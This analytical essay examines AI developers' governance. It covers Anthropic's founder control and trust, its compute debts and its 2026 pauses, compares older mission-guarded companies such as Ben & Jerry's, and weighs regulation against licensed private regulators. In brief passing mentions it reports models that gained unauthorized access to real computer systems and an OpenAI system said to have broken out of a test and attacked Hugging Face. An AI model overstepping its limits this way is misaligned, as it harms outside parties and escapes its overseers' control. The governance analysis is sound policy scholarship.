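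Dubach's *Two Anthropics* presents the contract dispute and court fight that followed as an example of what a company can lose by enforcing safety limits. Judged by how much the company stood to lose, this is the best evidence in Anthropic's record, because it kept its limits despite a public threat from a powerful customer who could harm its other business. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic by impressing staff and customers who shared its objections.

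The two decisions are less contradictory than they seem because they concern different kinds of restraint. A limit on use keeps Anthropic from taking part in something it considers wrong, even if the Pentagon can buy a similar system elsewhere. A pause is meant to change what happens in the world, so it achieves much less if rivals carry on. Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in Zurich, where some participants refused a harmful job even though someone else was certain to do it. Anthropic seems more willing to accept losses to avoid taking part in what it considers wrong than to slow the industry by itself.

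The dispute also complicates the case for public rules, because the pressure to remove a safeguard came from the state rather than from investors or staff, and a private company's governance resisted it. However, Hegseth addressed his ultimatum to Amodei, and the public accounts credit the company's management rather than the trust. The episode therefore most clearly shows the value of a founder with strong convictions.

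### The summer pauses and Amodei's appeal

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and had paused reinforcement learning in its riskier settings for several weeks.

Like OpenAI's first pause, this one followed the company's own accidents, and a purely commercial developer would also want to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers. The timing makes it harder to judge the pause's effect on Anthropic's business. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, but customers were paying for models Anthropic had already trained. Any delay would affect later models, at a time when Mowshowitz thought the company had fallen behind.

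On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first.

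Anthropic confirmed this position in its registration statement six weeks later. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept the evaluators but considers the other steps useless unless the whole industry takes part. He adds that Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The leaders who had told the public that somebody needed to slow down therefore gave investors a fairly clear warning that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

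Amodei's essay had some effect on rivals. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Dubach warns that AI developers may have adopted similar safety frameworks over the years because they faced the same regulatory pressure, rather than because they copied one another. Altman's promise is stronger evidence of imitation because he made it in direct response to Anthropic. But he copied the least demanding step, and nobody has yet copied one that requires a significant sacrifice.

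### The price of computing power

Anthropic will find it harder to slow down because it has agreed to pay for so much computing power. According to The Tech Portal, a 2 November amendment to the registration statement put the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. Under its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it must pay even if it does not use the computers.

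Only $69.8 billion of the total is due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford a brief pause. If withholding a model for three months cost it a fifth of its revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion, or less than 3% of those reserves. If it had no revenue, the reserves would not cover two years of bills at the first year's rate, even before it paid its staff.

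Anthropic needs to grow to pay the later bills. If the remaining $826 billion fell due evenly over nine years, it would owe about $92 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue. A long pause could leave it unable to pay. In Broccardo and colleagues' terms, the company has turned a cost it could avoid by shrinking into one it must pay regardless, so good behaviour that reduces revenue now threatens its survival sooner.

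Some suppliers have also made their funding depend on Anthropic's sales. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, which are hidden in the public copies of the contract. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt, and the rate rises to 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Class N shares keep such partners from voting, but partners can still discourage a delay when their payments to Anthropic depend on its sales.

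Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did in 2023, when Microsoft could have halted OpenAI's work. It buys from several competing cloud companies, which are presumably also bound by long contracts. The pressure on Anthropic will therefore come more from scheduled payments that its managers have to meet than from a sudden ultimatum.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic defends founder control by arguing that somebody has to hold the votes and that public shareholders would guard its mission less well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company calling its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests and reduce the value of their shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI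 Trust Fire The CEO?* reports a more specific warning that Anthropic may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

Such warnings have legal as well as moral value, because shareholders who bought after reading them will find it harder to claim that the company's restraint surprised them. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave them about $30 billion of the nearly $150 billion their shares were worth at the listing. Each would still be a billionaire several times over, but would gain much less from a further rise in the share price.

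The company also argues that good governance and commercial success support each other. It describes its culture as one in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". If that is true, the conflict that worries its critics will be rare, though the Pentagon dispute and the rewritten safety policy show that it sometimes happens.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, sees real but limited benefits in the structure. He told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. The trust is a weaker protection, in his view, because it cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors it disagrees with. He places more hope in the listing, because investors will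 ask questions that the company will want to answer. They will ask most often about profit, but some of the answers will reveal risks that a private company could have kept to itself.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the test will come when the public benefit is expensive. She thinks competition from Chinese models that answer dangerous questions could persuade American developers to loosen their limits. She also doubts that people in Silicon Valley can judge what benefits the public, because they are surrounded by colleagues who believe their work is good for humanity. This second problem is harder to fix with better voting rules, because founders who sincerely believe the world needs their next model will release it even if they have made charitable pledges and are unconcerned about shareholders.

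Tallarita concentrates on enforcement. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast about the registration statement, he and the host discuss what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. He had earlier proposed giving outsiders both the power to enforce a company's mission and a financial incentive to do so. Anthropic's trustees have some of that power but, by design, no financial incentive. The company regards this as the source of their independence, but on Tallarita's reasoning it makes enforcement depend on their goodwill, because they lose nothing if they fail to act.

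Who the trustees are therefore matters a great deal. Early trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The present chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has since joined. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Such trustees may be good at noticing a dishonest chief executive or a conflict of interest, but they would find it harder to judge whether a model is safe to release and would probably rely on the company's own staff for that.

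### When the founders leave

The second of the three tests is whether a constraint outlasts the people who set it up. The founders' share has no expiry date, but KSL reports that it ends once most of the founders are no longer involved. Mowshowitz says Class E shares end at the same time, and he expects the trust to run the company from then on. Founder control is therefore temporary, and the people most able to overrule the trust would lose their special votes together.

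Anthropic has also planned for a hostile buyer. After the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only one group will come up for election each year, so someone who bought most of the votes would have to wait to replace all the directors whom shareholders elect. This would protect the company most if the trust had also lost its share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose in that case, but this last protection is weak because PBC law lets them balance that purpose against profit almost as they see fit.

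Staggered terms might slow the trust down as well. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If Anthropic's charter does not let the trust remove its own directors freely, the trust might have to wait up to three years to replace a bad choice.

Timing is the larger difficulty, because the seven founders have stayed together for more than five years and nothing obliges them to leave. Mowshowitz expects them to keep control until well after the point when Anthropic expects runaway progress in AI. If Anthropic's forecasts are right, four of the seven founders will control the general vote while the company makes its most dangerous decisions. The trust will take over full power from them only later, and its trustees, chosen by earlier trustees, will then have to find directors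 willing to use it.

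## Older companies bound to a mission

Anthropic's founders still run the company, so nobody knows how its trust will work without them. Several older companies have already passed a social purpose on to people who did not found them.

The closest precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that it was the only earlier company to combine profit-seeking investors with guardians of a mission sharply at odds with profit, who chose their own successors and could override the investors. They call the result a spectacular failure. The company's former directors give a very different account, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the company's disputes.

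### How Ben & Jerry's kept its own board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. The company paid living wages and opposed giving growth hormones to dairy cattle. The founders kept control through dual-class shares after selling stock to the public in 1984, but by 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company.

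To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board of 11 directors. Unilever appointed two, and the other nine were independent and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled nearly everything else, including the choice of chief executive.

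For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and the directors say Unilever dropped the plan after they objected. In a letter later filed in court, Ben & Jerry's Independent Board (2025) also takes credit for supporting ingredients that are not genetically modified and the Milk with Dignity programme. It says people inside Unilever resisted both, though the company now promotes them. If the directors are right, guardians who lacked a founder's voting power changed business decisions for years, although none of these decisions seems to have cost Unilever much.

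### The dispute over Israel

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022, because selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. The chief executive added a promise, which the independent directors had not approved, to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law does not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories, so leaving the territories meant leaving Israel too.

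The announcement led to lawsuits in both countries and criticism from American politicians. More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the right to sell the ice cream indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. By the end of 2025 Unilever had moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum.

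Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians harmed the investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The evidence of harm to investors is weaker than their summary suggests. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period, but acknowledge that it published disappointing results at about the same time. According to the headline of the news article they cite, the fall was due to rising commodity prices. Another headline they cite links the later departure of Unilever's chief executive to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever clearly paid legal fees and lost management time and goodwill in the dispute, but nobody has shown that the dispute cost it billions.

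The harm to the mission is easier to see. Zinger's licence was about to expire, and he ended up as an owner. The directors went to court over the transfer, so they did not regard it as a success, even though a defender could argue that Ben & Jerry's had at least stopped taking part in sales it considered wrong, like the people in Zurich who refused the harmful job.

They did gain something from the first settlement. Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers who grow them. Fried and Reiter count such payments as money extracted through "hold-up power", though supporters of the mission could see them as a partial victory. The directors claim, however, that Unilever did not keep its promise to the farmers, and an arbitrator found that Unilever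 had reasonably refused to pay the first groups selected by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

### What the directors say

Unilever's side has portrayed Mittal as a "lone wolf" pursuing a personal cause. Ben & Jerry's Independent Board denies this and says Kevin Havelock, a senior Unilever executive, voted for the resolution on the occupied territories. It accuses Unilever of mishandling its negotiations with Zinger, and alleges that Peter ter Kulve, now Magnum's chief executive, told the head of Ben & Jerry's in 2024 to "fix your board" or lose his job. These are one side's accusations in a lawsuit, and Unilever has denied the directors' claims.

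The two sides also disagree about whether the 2021 decision fell within the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and farming, and that its charter calls the mission "nonpartisan". But the mission statement also includes support for "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice" and a preference for public spending on human needs over weapons, according to slides from ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors. Mittal pointed out that the company had once bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to protest against the invasion of Kuwait.

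The founders have sided with the directors. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New* (2026) reports that Greenfield gave up his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone. The founders' support makes it hard to argue that the later directors abandoned the founders' purpose. That purpose was broad enough for the directors to take a position that Unilever probably never imagined when it signed the agreement.

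HEC Paris' *When Corporate Purpose Meets Shareholder Power* (2026), a business-school case study, draws a different lesson from Fried and Reiter's: a campaigning brand inside a large group needs not only an independent board but also clear rules about who decides what and how to settle disputes. The directors could start an expensive fight by objecting to a licence, but they lacked the means to win it because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the staff and the money.

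### How the owner replaced the guardians

Magnum got around the rule that protected the directors from dismissal by changing Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years. The limit counted years already served, so it ended the terms of Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had left by January and that the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

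In Sustainability Online's *Ben & Jerry’s seeks to ‘safeguard’ its social mission*, the company's new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, defends the changes as a way to make the board more accountable. A term limit is reasonable, and Mittal had served for more than ten years, but an owner that can apply a new limit to past service can remove almost any experienced director who protects the mission. The company's charitable foundation also lost its funding after a dispute over an audit. It has since joined the directors' lawsuit, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, while Magnum says it remains committed to funding the foundation.

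Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case in August 2026. Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026) reports that claims about corporate control and some financial obligations survived. Days later the company appointed three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen says the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson says they give the company the governance that the merger agreement requires.

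The new directors have long experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to ESG Dive, and are not obviously loyal to the owner. The brand also still campaigns. Its spokesperson told Food Processing that it had recently taken positions on immigration enforcement, voting rights and transgender rights. But it has become doubtful whether the brand can take a position that its owner strongly opposes. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that Cohen and Greenfield have explored moving the business into employee ownership, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

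On the three tests, this record is better than "failure" implies. The guardians held to their position when it was expensive, and the structure kept working for two decades after the founders gave up control. But the owner reversed the guardians' most expensive decision within a year and removed them within five.

### Guardians who do too much

The usual criticism of mission guardians, which the Harvard Law Review chapter also makes, is that they will give way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but also warn that the freedom that lets guardians resist investors lets them act rashly. They describe guardians as "agents without principals" because investors cannot replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for achieving something as open-ended as the good of society.

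Fried and Reiter's second example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. They argue that it nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competing companies. This example is less certain than the first because the law firm that investigated the dismissal found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. The directors may have mishandled a dispute about honesty rather than pursued their mission too zealously. Fried and Reiter reply that the outcome was the same whatever the motive.

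They also concede that guardians who harm investors have not necessarily failed, since the founders may have intended to sacrifice profit. Suppose guardians block ten products, each of which would have earned $1 billion. Nine were harmless, but the tenth would have cost outsiders $50 billion. Investors have lost $10 billion and can fairly complain about nine of the ten decisions, but society as a whole is $40 billion better off. Guardians who never blocked a harmless product would probably be letting some dangerous ones through.

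Fried and Reiter's remedy is to let investors end the arrangement by a large majority, as Anthropic's investors once could. They expect investors not to use this power when humanity is really in danger. That assumes investors can recognize the danger. In the hard cases, informed people disagree about the risk, and investors who stand to profit from a release would decide whether the guardians were being unreasonable.

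The AI and ice cream examples are most alike in structure. In both industries the purpose is vague, the people who guard it choose their own successors, and others supply the money. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's present directors are unlikely to repeat the events of 2023, partly because engineers could take any abandoned project to another company. They expect the risk to grow over the decades as new directors face questions nobody can foresee.

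AI developers differ from Ben & Jerry's mostly in what their guardians protect. A decision to withhold an unsafe model is about an AI developer's main product, so it is much closer to the stated mission than a decision about one foreign licence was to the mission of Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's Foundation also appoints the company's whole board, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's had only limited powers. If the guardians of a dangerous AI system do too little, they could allow a catastrophe, which is a much greater harm than leaving some of an ice-cream brand's farmers and customers worse off. An AI developer might therefore reasonably accept more risk of excessive caution than Unilever would.

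Fried and Reiter reach a conclusion similar to the chapter's. They expect few companies to install guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that if only one or two AI developers have guardians, the others will rush to take up whatever profitable work those developers abandon.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled some large businesses for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and another foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. In Germany, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares in the engineering group Bosch, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes.

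The economist Steen Thomsen and his co-authors estimate that about 60% of Danish foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. They have also generally found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as the rest. This is the best evidence that an owner with no personal stake can run a business competently long after the founder has died. Some of the difference in survival may arise because founders tend to give foundations businesses that have already done well.

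Foundations seem to work better when they keep some distance from the managers they supervise. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies were more profitable when the foundation's governance was more separate from the company's. This is only a correlation, but if distance caused the higher profits, the finding favours Anthropic's outside trustees over OpenAI's overlapping boards.

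However, these studies measured survival and profit, not harm to outsiders, so they cannot show that foundations make companies more careful. For example, a foundation can own a brewery for a century and spend the dividends on science without reducing the harm that alcohol does.

Fried and Reiter argue that such foundations have little reason to restrain their companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the business a stable base and to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and humanitarian causes. It can pay for this support only if the company keeps making money. The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company supports a school and depends on the company's income in the same way. These owners seldom face the choice between profit and purpose that a safety-minded AI developer must make.

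Hershey did face one such choice between the community and money, but a public official outside the company's governance made it. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake, and the company's share price rose by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale because it might hurt the local community, and the trustees gave it up after he obtained a temporary court order. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff criticize the outcome as costly for both the shareholders and the school, though the town's residents might see it differently.

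### The record of public benefit corporations

Companies have been able to register as PBCs in Delaware only since 2013, so few have had time to outlast their founders, but the evidence on funding is encouraging. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that venture capital firms, including some with no special social aims, were investing in PBCs, mostly young ones. Profit-seeking investors evidently do not see the form as a serious obstacle, perhaps because they do not expect it to make much difference.

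Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than 10% of the benefit corporations it checked in several states had published the reports required by law. Delaware requires less reporting, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a public benefit corporation (PBC) there has complied.

Lawsuits over purpose have given companies no more guidance. Fried and Reiter say Delaware's courts have still not explained how directors should balance profit against purpose, and cite lawyers who wrote in 2022 that no case law dealt specifically with PBCs. The statute lets few people sue and gives them little reason to, which is a likelier explanation for the lack of case law than PBCs having kept their promises.

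### DeepMind's ethics board

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is the closest parallel in the AI industry to the sale of Ben & Jerry's. Tallarita notes that the terms of the sale called for an independent ethics board to supervise DeepMind's work on artificial general intelligence. Like Cohen and Greenfield, DeepMind's founders asked for protection when they had the most bargaining power.

Google never said publicly who sat on the ethics board. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more legal independence and that Google had refused. Those negotiations suggest that the ethics board had not given the founders the protection they wanted.

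The directors of Ben & Jerry's had named seats, written powers and a contract they could take to court, and they fought Unilever in public. DeepMind's board had none of these in any form that outsiders could check, and the public had no way to know if it ever objected to something Google wanted. At both companies, the promises made in the sale were weak because the buyer gains control of the money and the staff once the deal closes, while the sellers keep only their right to complain. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the Ben & Jerry's agreement was ever designed to last.

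### Pressures the older companies escaped

An ice-cream maker that turns down a profitable market loses some sales, but its customers can still buy its products the following year. A brewery or a chocolate company can grow slowly for a decade without becoming obsolete. AI developers fear that a rival with a better model will take most of their customers, or that whoever first builds a very powerful system will stay ahead permanently. A guardian of the mission who asks for six months of caution may therefore be asking the company to give up its place in the industry.

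The older companies also needed much less outside money. Ben & Jerry's had one rich owner after 2000, and an established company such as Novo Nordisk can pay for much of its growth from its own profits. A foundation that controls such a company does not have to persuade new investors to accept its terms every year or two. Anthropic's guardians, by contrast, have to consider how each decision will affect the company's ability to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

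The contrast is greatest in how much influence staff have. According to Ben & Jerry's Independent Board, Unilever moved to replace the brand's chief executive in March 2025 on four days' notice. Ben & Jerry's kept operating without him, whereas OpenAI's staff had Sam Altman back as chief executive within five days of his firing.

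## Whether public rules can do what private arrangements cannot

Staff and investors can overrule an AI developer's board because they have somewhere else to go. A law that bound every developer would leave them no less constrained firm to join. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, called for government controls within weeks of the crisis at OpenAI. In a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent work, Matteo Gatti sets out his reasoning. Joined to the Harvard Law Review chapter's conclusion, the argument for public rules runs:

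1. An investor who cannot outvote a mission guardian can hire the staff instead. Tallarita compares Microsoft's offer to Altman to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.
2. A watertight promise to forgo profit would not help, because investors would fund competitors that were vaguer about their intentions.
3. If one rule binds every developer, nobody gains by moving to a less constrained one.
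4. The rule works even on people who care only about money, provided that breaking it costs more than it earns.
5. People outside the firm can enforce it, whatever the board wants.

Tallarita argues for points 1 and 2. He and the chapter leave the rest mostly implicit. Both conclude that government must act, but neither explains in detail why its rules would work better.

Tallarita makes a separate argument about catastrophe. Corporate governance handles surprises by giving someone the right to decide what happens to the company's property, but that right is useless if nobody can switch the AI off. He therefore wants controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. An official could not switch off such a system either, so this is an argument for acting before a developer trains or releases a model.

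Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* (2026) criticizes private decisions even when they are cautious. Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release and shared it with chosen partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix security flaws. The essay objects that no outside body evaluated the model and that Anthropic alone decided what to do about it. On this view, even a company that always chose well would be making decisions that belong to the public.

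### What one rule does to pay

In the example with 100 researchers, each produces and earns $10 million a year at the less constrained firm or $8 million at the constrained one. Thirty of them prefer the constrained firm for safety reasons. Suppose a law forbids some or all of the risky work that accounts for the $2 million difference.

| Rule for both firms | Pay at the less constrained firm | Pay at the constrained firm | Total output forgone each year |
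|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $8 million | $60 million |
| Half as strict as the constrained firm's own | $9 million | $8 million | $130 million |
| As strict as the constrained firm's own | $8 million | $8 million | $200 million |

Under the strict rule, the seventy researchers who care only about pay no longer have a reason to avoid the constrained firm. If frontier work takes at least fifty people, a constrained firm that would have closed because it could attract only thirty can now recruit the other twenty. The weaker rule also helps, because it reduces the pay a researcher gives up by joining the constrained firm from $2 million a year to $1 million, a loss that people with moderate convictions may accept.

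The same happens with capital. In the earlier example, the constrained developer had to find backers willing to accept 8% instead of 10%. If the strict rule brings both returns to 8%, that handicap disappears. Some investors and researchers may then leave AI for other industries, which would slow the whole field.

The rule also makes people who never volunteered pay. The seventy pay $140 million of the $200 million in the last row. The thirty were already giving up the other $60 million, so on these figures society gains only if the rule prevents more than $140 million of harm a year. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are small can therefore oppose the rule while agreeing that it would work as intended.

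A public rule levels competition between firms only if they obey it. The less constrained firm would gain $140 million a year by secretly breaking the rule. If regulators had a one in ten chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $1.4 billion to deter it.

### What regulators know and can afford

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues in detail against giving a central government regulator the job of constraining AI developers. Ball argues that companies know far more about their models than officials do, and that officials in technical fields tend to defer to the firms they supervise, often without any corruption. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, think the gap in expertise may be even wider in AI than elsewhere. Fathom's *What Markets Can and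 Can’t Do for AI Governance* adds that AI development moves in weeks and months. Fathom favours a partnership between government and private bodies, and Ball was a fellow there.

A regulator can narrow this gap by putting the burden of proof on the developer. An official who could not build a frontier model can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether it went ahead after a bad result. OpenAI itself has called for structured safety documentation of advanced training runs. Deciding which results are good enough is harder, and the state needs its own experts to do it. Ball concedes in a footnote that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able ones.

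Funding is a harder problem to solve. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the American Commerce Department, enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. Ball points out that both parties support these controls, yet Congress has not given the bureau the funding it needs, and its computer systems are out of date. Tallarita also says that state attorneys general are too busy and short of staff to police nonprofits. He gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone will enforce OpenAI's mission, but it applies equally to an AI statute that relies on the same offices.

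### Lobbying, relocation and reluctant officials

Companies that dislike a rule can try to change it. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues for external regulation of AI and warns against letting corporations undermine it. The November 2026 scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia suggests how that can happen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed after the story became public.

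Lobbying against AI laws also fails sometimes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Ball worries as much about pressure from professions and businesses that face competition from AI. A powerful general regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies one office to lobby for limits that protect their incomes. Those limits could hold the technology back without making anybody safer. This is a good reason to give a regulator narrow powers over severe risks, but a weaker reason to have no regulator.

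A developer could also leave the jurisdiction. If a foreign company outside the law still paid $10 million, the $2 million gap in the example would reappear, and only researchers unwilling to emigrate would ignore it. A legislature can reduce this problem by regulating everyone who sells in its market, wherever they are based. Such a law would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and uses it only there. Ball notes that the chips are much easier to track than the software, but he doubts that controls on chips could serve as a broader system of AI oversight.

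Officials may want fewer limits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein fear that governments competing for military advantage could become the most dangerous actors, and the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic in 2026 are consistent with that fear. The same administration also worked against state regulation. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the Senate.

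xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

Voters can replace such officials, but not Anthropic's trustees. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, beat a sitting state senator in a primary four months later with 69.5% of the vote. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But a later election could remove supporters of regulation.

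### Harm that comes with the product

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Hart and Zingales would not leave everything to regulation because they doubt that government can make companies bear the full cost of every harm. They also want owners to refuse to do damage that nobody can cheaply undo, such as the pollution from burning coal.

A legislature can also ban coal-burning, but it cannot foresee every choice that combines a benefit with a danger. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief. Lawmakers could prohibit that ability, but hospitals would then lose a useful defence. If they allowed it, someone at the developer would still have to decide who gets access, how soon, and under what supervision, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. A law can make the company consider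 such decisions carefully and punish it for reckless ones, but it still leaves many of them to the company, so the convictions of its directors and staff continue to matter.

### Licensing private regulators

Ball proposes instead that private regulators compete under government supervision. A public commission would license several regulators after checking their technical ability and independence from the industry. Each would write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which regulator to use.

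In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent companies, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. Victims could therefore still sue a company whose system broke out of a test and attacked them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

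Part of the attraction is that tort law works badly. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and administrators. Under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, victims receive about 85%. Juries with no knowledge of AI would also set standards for the industry by ruling on individual, unusual accidents.

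The scheme's weakness is that joining is voluntary. Suppose the private standards were as strict as the constrained firm's own. Adopting them would cost its rival $140 million a year in lost output, so the rival would join only if it expected misuse claims to cost it more than that. The constrained firm already meets the standards and would join, paying only for the audit. The scheme would therefore attract the firms that need it least, unless courts had already made careless firms pay large damages. It would also do little about catastrophe, because no court can collect more in damages than a company is worth.

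Ball anticipates that developers might flock to the most lenient regulator. He answers that the commission could revoke that regulator's licence, which would strip all its clients of protection. Developers would have reason to avoid a lax regulator, but the penalty may be too severe to impose. If four leading developers shared a regulator and one of them caused an accident, revoking the licence would expose all four to lawsuits. A commission might well decide to overlook the regulator's failings instead.

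The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed a similar scheme, in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that stayed out would only go without that protection, so the bill would have had the same trouble attracting a careless firm.

### Rewarding firms with a mission guardian

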